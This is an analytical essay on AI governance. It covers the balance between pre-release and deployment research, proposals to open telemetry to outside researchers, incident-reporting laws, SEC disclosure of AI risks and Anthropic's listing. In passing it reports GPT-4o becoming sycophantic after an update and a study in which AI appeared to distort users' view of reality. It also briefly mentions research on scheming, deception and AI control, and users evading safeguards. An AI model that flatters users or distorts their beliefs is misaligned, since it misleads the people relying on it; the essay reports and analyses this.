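The evidence that a focus on existential risk caused these gaps is weaker. The authors argue that alignment and evaluation research grew out of a philosophy that treats the model itself as the danger, which spread from companies to universities. Yet Silva and Oduro found that only 28 papers, or 1.3% of their safety sample, covered controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability tests, and biological risk. Interpretability (the study of how models work internally), attacks on models, and alignment training made up 72%.

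A researcher may study interpretability to reduce existential risk or to build a more reliable product, and topic counts can't show which. The study has no interviews or funding records, which would be needed to separate the two motives. Some work on catastrophic risk also appears in system cards or on company websites instead of at conferences.

### The case for research before release

Some of the imbalance is justified. Developers should check for the most severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, before the public can use it, because evidence from deployment might come only after a disaster. Once a company has released a model's weights, it cannot recall every copy. Testing before release also lets developers create rare or dangerous situations on purpose, compare two versions under the same conditions, and fix a fault before it reaches every application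 built on the model.

Strauss and colleagues are right that such tests miss a lot. Benchmarks mostly test for failures researchers already know about. Many applications combine a model with search, filters and company data, and outside developers who use the model through an API may not add the safeguards its maker uses in its own app. Anthropic similarly says that language models' uses are hard to understand, despite considerable testing, because of the scale and variety of what the models can do.

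OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o in spring 2025 shows how the two kinds of research can work together. After an update, users complained that the model agreed with almost anything. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no deployment evaluations specifically tracking sycophancy. It also said it had research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made it part of the deployment process. Anthropic researchers had published work on sycophancy in 2023. Using the existing research before release and watching for the problem afterward would have helped more than publishing more papers.

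### Opening telemetry to outsiders

The proposed remedy relies on telemetry, the records that a deployed system produces as it runs. For high-risk applications, a company would provide three privacy-protected data feeds through a secure API:

- Event logs with differential privacy, a method that adds random noise so that results reveal very little about any one person.
- System traces showing inputs, outputs and any safety measures that intervened.
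- Model records giving the version, training methods and known limitations.

Suppose a health chatbot starts giving more confident answers after an update. Understanding the change would require combining the feeds, because the logs might show users asking fewer follow-up questions, the traces might show that a warning had stopped appearing, and the model records would identify the version responsible.

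Verified academics would get access to limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand records as they can with a subpoena. The authors argue that this would take modest technical work, because monitoring tools such as OpenTelemetry and Langfuse already record traces in structured formats.

Protecting privacy looks harder than they suggest. Adding noise works well for counts, such as how often a filter blocked a reply, but a trace may include a person's account of an illness or a divorce, and removing the name may not hide who wrote it. Researchers could instead run approved queries on the company's servers and take away only grouped results, but then they couldn't check individual cases.

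The remedy also needs safe harbors that protect companies from liability for sharing data and researchers from liability for testing systems in good faith. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a version in which a company can receive a lower penalty or immunity if it finds a violation through systematic auditing, reports it promptly and corrects it. Serious or bad-faith cases can be excluded. Strauss and colleagues do not settle how far the protection they propose would go. A reasonable rule would protect companies from being sued for sharing records but leave them responsible for the harm those records reveal.

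Their proposal is modeled on the suspicious activity reports that US banks must file with the Treasury's financial crimes agency. The law protects banks that file in good faith but forbids them to reveal that a report exists. That secrecy makes the reports a poor precedent for letting academics publish what they find, though a useful one for reporting to regulators.

### What companies have released since

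Outside researchers now have some access. In August 2026, Anthropic (2026) described a pilot in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and groups at Stanford and Oxford designed their own studies of Claude. Each study covered roughly 250,000 conversations from the Claude app or its coding tool. A researcher wrote a question, Claude answered it for every conversation, and the researcher received only categories and percentages. The Stanford group found that over half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect other people or are hard to undo.

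The researchers could publish findings Anthropic disliked, and Anthropic could review the work only for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and material that might help people misuse Claude. The company altered or removed some categories about evading its safeguards, which affected less than 5% of conversations in each study.

But nobody outside the company could read the conversations, so mistakes in Claude's sorting were hard to catch. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude conversations. Anthropic called the pilot slow and resource-intensive and has not decided whether it can expand it. The pilot is the closest thing yet to the access that Strauss and colleagues want, but Anthropic chose the partners and can end the program.

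OpenAI has concentrated on how people use its products. Since February 2026, its OpenAI Signals reports have regularly provided data on ChatGPT adoption by region and age group. A separate program offers selected economists $25,000, a monthly stipend for an assistant, and approved usage data under a confidentiality agreement. Both can improve knowledge about AI at work, but neither is designed mainly to find harm.

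*Who's in Charge?* (2026) comes closer to the behavioral research that was missing in 2025. It analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 and found signs of severe user vulnerability in about one in 300. In 0.048%, the AI appeared to have distorted the user's view of reality. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 48,000 cases daily. The study is evidence that some researchers with access to company data examine these risks, but one study cannot show how common such work has become.

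Disclosure overall has not clearly improved. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gave companies an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, though the averages are not strictly comparable because the index changed its criteria and added companies. Companies still disclosed little about how their models are used after release and with what effects, which were among the lowest-scoring topics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists the prevalence and severity of emerging risks as gaps in the evidence, and considers greater access to deployment data relevant to judging how well safeguards work.

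### Incident reports to regulators

The law now requires some reporting, mostly about severe events. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Critical safety incidents include losing control of a model in a way that injures someone. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The act exempts the reports from public records requests.

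The EU's AI Act covers a wider range of harm. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. These can involve death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

Neither law gives academics a right to telemetry. An incident report also depends on someone recognizing an event as serious, but dependence on a chatbot or a small bias in hiring may become visible only across thousands of ordinary conversations. Telemetry access would help most with these gradual harms.

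### Effects on market concentration

The citation counts show that a few companies have great influence over research, but citations don't measure market share. Telemetry has a stronger link to competition. A company with millions of users can learn from their complaints and failed requests how to make its product safer. A newcomer has to discover the same problems with far fewer users, and may repeat the larger company's mistakes if that company publishes nothing.

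Independent studies would make some of those lessons available to everyone, but users would still need portable memory to take their history to another assistant. Telemetry rules could even help incumbents, since a large company can spread the cost of secure access over many more customers. Reuel and colleagues warn that reporting requirements could burden small developers more than large ones.

The proposed rules would apply to high-risk applications. These could include a small medical startup's product, but it is unclear whether they would include a general chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people. Adding a threshold based on the number of users, as the EU's Digital Markets Act does for gatekeepers, would put more of the cost on the companies whose private knowledge gives them the greatest advantage.

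## Disclosing AI risks in US company filings

Telemetry access would help researchers and regulators study how AI systems affect people. Investors have narrower questions, such as whether a company could lose customers if a model fails. Moure and three co-authors argue in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly et al., 2025) that US law already provides most of what is needed to answer such questions.

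### What listed companies already report

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates US securities markets. Publicly traded companies send it an annual report, the 10-K, on their business, finances and risks, as well as shorter quarterly reports. They also file an 8-K within four business days of certain events. Some events, such as bankruptcy, always require an 8-K, while others require one only if the company judges them material.

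A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For an uncertain event, US courts weigh its probability against its magnitude. A 5% chance of losing the product that brings in half a company's revenue may well be material, while a near-certain ten-minute outage usually isn't. The courts have set no numerical cutoff, so companies have to use judgment.

The proposal copies a cybersecurity rule that the SEC adopted in 2023. A listed company must report a material cyber incident under a dedicated heading of Form 8-K, Item 1.05, within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. It may not unreasonably delay that decision. Each 10-K must also describe how the company manages cyber risk and who oversees that work.

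Strauss and colleagues say the rule has made reports faster and easier to compare, and that companies adapted easily because they had had SEC guidance on what to discuss since 2011. The rule was still in force in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins’ SEC* (2026), although the SEC had recently dropped a prominent cybersecurity case against the software company SolarWinds.

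### What the 8-K filings show

The authors collected 7,856 AI-related 8-Ks that 1,741 companies filed between 1 November 2022 and 18 September 2025. Most were about business deals or financial results. GPT-5 nano, an OpenAI model, classified the tone of the 7,440 filings that had enough readable text. It labeled 4,952 positive (67%), 1,367 negative (18%) and 1,121 neutral (15%).

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies use the 8-K to promote their AI business and rarely to report its risks. Their data support the claim about promotion better than the claim about risks. Companies file 8-Ks to announce contracts and earnings, so the filings would tend to be positive even if every company were candid. Tone is also a poor measure of content, since a cheerful announcement of a cloud contract may reveal a serious dependency, and a negative filing may only report a bad quarter. They don't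 compare these filings with 8-Ks on other subjects, and they don't describe checking the model's labels by hand.

Researchers would need a different test to show that companies hid risks. They would have to collect known AI failures at listed companies, judge which were material, and search for the matching 8-Ks.

The most common heading was Item 8.01, a voluntary catch-all. The authors read this as a sign of confusion, but it may be the correct choice when no other item fits. The authors also say smaller companies drive the filings, since Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Google filed only 9 to 14 each. That is at least twice the dataset's average of 4.5 per company, and these companies account for under 1% of the total because there are only five of them.

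The evidence from annual reports is more persuasive. About 56% of Fortune 500 companies listed AI as a risk factor in their 2024 10-Ks, but the authors cite an academic study that found the discussion superficial. SEC staff also repeatedly wrote to companies asking for specifics. As a securities lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government points out, it is easy to write a risk factor that would fit 95% of companies and tell investors very little.

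Lawsuits are weaker evidence. Strauss and colleagues count 7 securities class actions over AI claims in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in part of 2025, but three small numbers can't establish the "near exponential" rise the researchers describe.

### The five proposals

The first proposal is for SEC guidance on how existing rules apply to AI. The guidance would give examples of incidents that could be material, including systemic model failures, major outages, errors that require a company to compensate many customers, and the loss of an essential outside model. Guidance doesn't bind companies, but it influences what they file, and SEC staff could issue it without a new rule.

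The second is a dedicated AI-incident item on the 8-K. A company would file when an AI failure meaningfully affected its operations, customers, compliance or finances, but not merely because it changed a model.

AI failures can be harder to date than break-ins. A lending model may get slightly worse every week without anyone calling it an incident. The authors therefore suggest that companies watch measures they mostly track already, such as loan approval rates, fraud detection and how often users get past a model's safeguards. If a measure moved far from its historical baseline, the company would conduct an internal review, and lawyers would then decide whether the cause was material. The Social Science Research Council's *Quality over Quantity* (2025), an earlier version of the proposal, also lists exposure to self-harm content.

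Third, each 10-K would get a standing section on AI. In it, the company would disclose where it uses AI, who is accountable for it, how it tests its systems, and which model providers, data sources and cloud companies it depends on. Machine-readable tags would let analysts compare thousands of reports. This looks like the most useful of the five for studying market power, because companies would disclose their dependencies before anything goes wrong.

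The fourth is enforcement, especially against "AI washing", in which companies exaggerate their use of AI.

The fifth proposal would push large private companies to report publicly. Before 2012, a company with 500 shareholders of record generally had to register with the SEC, and the authors say this forced Google and Facebook to go public. The JOBS Act of 2012 raised the threshold to 2,000 shareholders, or 500 who don't meet the law's tests of income or wealth, and it stopped counting employees who received shares as pay. A special purpose vehicle, which pools many people's money to buy shares, counts as a single shareholder.

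Strauss and colleagues propose counting the people behind each investment vehicle, narrowing the exemption for employees, and limiting how much a company can raise privately before it has to report. For example, a company might have to report once it had raised $1 billion over its lifetime or had 250 shareholders. This goes well beyond reversing the 2012 changes, since the shareholder threshold before then was 500. It would also affect companies that have little to do with the AI race. In *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* (2025), an opinion piece written without Moure, Strauss and O'Reilly name the payments company Stripe among those that disclose too little.

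### A company that loses its model

Suppose a listed company earns $200 million a year, $120 million of it from a customer-service assistant that runs on another company's model. On Monday the model's developer cuts off access. By Tuesday engineers have moved the assistant to a rival model, but the answers are worse, and customers who together pay $40 million a year say they may leave.

The loss of access sets off an internal review. Managers put the chance of losing those customers at 30%, which makes the expected loss $12 million, or 6% of revenue. On Wednesday the company's lawyers decide that this is material. Under the proposed item, the company would have until the following Tuesday to file an 8-K describing what happened, which product it affected and the likely cost. In its next 10-K, the company would explain whether it now keeps a second model ready.

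Present rules cover part of this. If the developer ended a contract on which the company's business substantially depended, the company would probably already have to report the termination. If the developer left the contract in place but slowed or restricted access, the company might have no obvious heading to report it under except Item 8.01, which is voluntary. The new item would cover such cases.

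Investors would also have known about the dependency beforehand from the standing 10-K section, and might have asked about a backup. But the rules wouldn't stop the developer from cutting off access. They also wouldn't have covered Windsurf's loss of Claude, because Windsurf was private.

### Anthropic's listing and OpenAI's plans

In October 2025 the authors could treat both leading AI startups, OpenAI and Anthropic, as private, but only OpenAI still is. Anthropic (2026) publicly filed its S-1 registration statement on 26 October 2026. Its shares began trading on 19 November after it raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. As a listed company, Anthropic now has to file 10-Ks and 8-Ks.

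In June 2026, OpenAI confidentially submitted preliminary paperwork for an IPO, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that the company expected to be ready to list in 2027. Meanwhile, it was arranging about $30 billion in private funding, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*.

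Anthropic listed without any change to the JOBS Act, which makes the fifth proposal look less urgent, but the proposal still matters because it affects when companies disclose their accounts. Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, before the public had seen a full set of its accounts. A lower threshold would have required the company to publish them years earlier, when customers and regulators had more options for responding.

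The S-1 is also a good test of what disclosure can reveal about dependencies. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has committed to buying at least $475 billion of cloud computing, including at least $389.9 billion from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. It owes much of that even if its customers use little. By contrast, about 80% of its revenue comes from businesses that pay according to use, and many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice.

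This is some of the best evidence yet on lock-in, and it is mixed. Weak contracts suggest that business customers can leave, at least on paper, though a contract can't show how much stored context they would lose. But Anthropic is also offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year deals with non-cancellable minimum spending. Moure and colleagues' account of the context flywheel omits this older way of keeping customers.

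All of this was disclosed under ordinary securities rules, which already require a company going public to explain hundreds of billions of dollars in obligations. The proposed 10-K section would add more to the filings of the thousands of companies that buy AI, whose dependence on a single model may never appear in their accounts.

### Whether disclosure can reduce concentration

Better information could weaken a dominant supplier indirectly. Investors might charge a company more for capital if it relied on one model, which would give its managers a reason to pay for a second. If hundreds of tagged 10-Ks named the same provider, competition authorities could spot a bottleneck that they could not see in any single filing. McEachran (2026) already treats Anthropic's reliance on its suppliers as a warning to other businesses in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about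 vendor dependency*.

Disclosure could also have the opposite effect. Investors who learn how exposed a small company is may prefer Google, which has its own models, chips and data centers. Learning that a rival depends on Amazon also doesn't enable a startup to build its own data center.

Disclosure of this kind doesn't give competitors access to anyone's data either. A 10-K might reveal that a company's assistant depends on records held in Slack, but a competitor could read those records, with the user's consent, only if data access were mandatory. The SEC proposal is therefore mainly a way to inform investors and, through them, to improve how companies manage risk. Any reduction in concentration would be a side effect, and the authors offer no evidence of its size.

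### Harm that investors may overlook

Materiality depends on the size of the company. A lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government notes that even a ransomware attack may be immaterial to a business large enough to absorb it. The $12 million expected loss in the example above is 6% of a small company's revenue but 0.006% of the revenue of a company that takes in $200 billion. The largest AI companies would therefore have the most room to leave risks undisclosed, even though their mistakes affect the most people.

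The test also counts harm to other people only to the extent that it affects the company. If a chatbot gives thousands of users bad medical advice and none of them sues or leaves, investors may have little reason to care. The mismatch is even larger for catastrophic risks, because shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, while the loss to everyone else has no such limit.

Strauss and O'Reilly prefer materiality to rules based on a model's capabilities because courts and boards already understand it and because it depends on evidence instead of hype. They accept that no disclosure system will fix every AI risk. Harm to the public can become material through lawsuits, fines and lost trust. That process works reasonably well for scandals, but it is slow and doesn't help with harm that nobody traces to the company. Incident reports to regulators, like those California and the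 EU now require, suit such cases better.

Anthropic's S-1 also shows that a risk warning can be so broad that it is hard to price or act on. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the filing warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that the document mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger, and calls such filings "mostly repetitious boilerplate".

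Legal scholars have long doubted that mandatory disclosure works. Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that it often fails because people don't read what they receive, or can't use it. Their main targets were consumer disclosures, such as loan terms and medical consent forms. The objection is weaker for SEC filings, which professional analysts read.

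There is also evidence that securities filings can protect people who aren't investors. Since 2010, US law has required listed mine owners to include their safety records in their financial reports, although regulators already published those records. Hans Christensen and colleagues (2017) compared these mines with mines outside the rule and found that citations for safety violations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%. But the mining law requires companies to report specified violations whether or not they are material. An AI rule could similarly require disclosure above a fixed threshold, such as the number of people an error affected, so that a giant company couldn't omit a serious failure because it was too small to matter to its finances.

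### The SEC's response

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee has asked for something similar but milder. It found AI disclosures "uneven and inconsistent", and recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, describe any board oversight of it, and report on how they deploy it, including any material effects on internal operations and consumers. Its recommendations did not include a new 8-K item. According to *SEC Advisory Committee Joins Public Companies in Seeking AI-Related Disclosure Guidance* (Sherman and Lewin, 2025), SEC chairman Paul Atkins responded that investors could rely on the current "principles-based rules". In January 2026 the SEC asked for ideas for trimming corporate disclosure, which makes a new AI section unlikely soon.

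In May 2026 the agency also proposed letting companies replace their quarterly reports with a single mid-year one. *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reports that adviser and investor groups, including the CFA Institute, objected that this would widen information gaps. *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (Keep It Quarterly, 2026), a page from a campaign against the plan, counts more than 200,000 public comments, 99% of them opposed. The plan was still a proposal in August 2026.

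Strauss and colleagues were willing to accept fewer regular reports in exchange for better event-driven ones. They disclose that O'Reilly is an investor in the Long-Term Stock Exchange, which has campaigned for twice-yearly reporting. The SEC's proposal would allow fewer regular reports but would not add an 8-K item for AI. It relies on the existing 8-K to keep investors informed between reports, as Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting on New Form 10-S* explains. If an AI system failed in January and no 8-K item applied, investors in a company on the calendar year would normally see the effects in a quarterly report by mid-May. Under the proposal, they might wait until mid-August.
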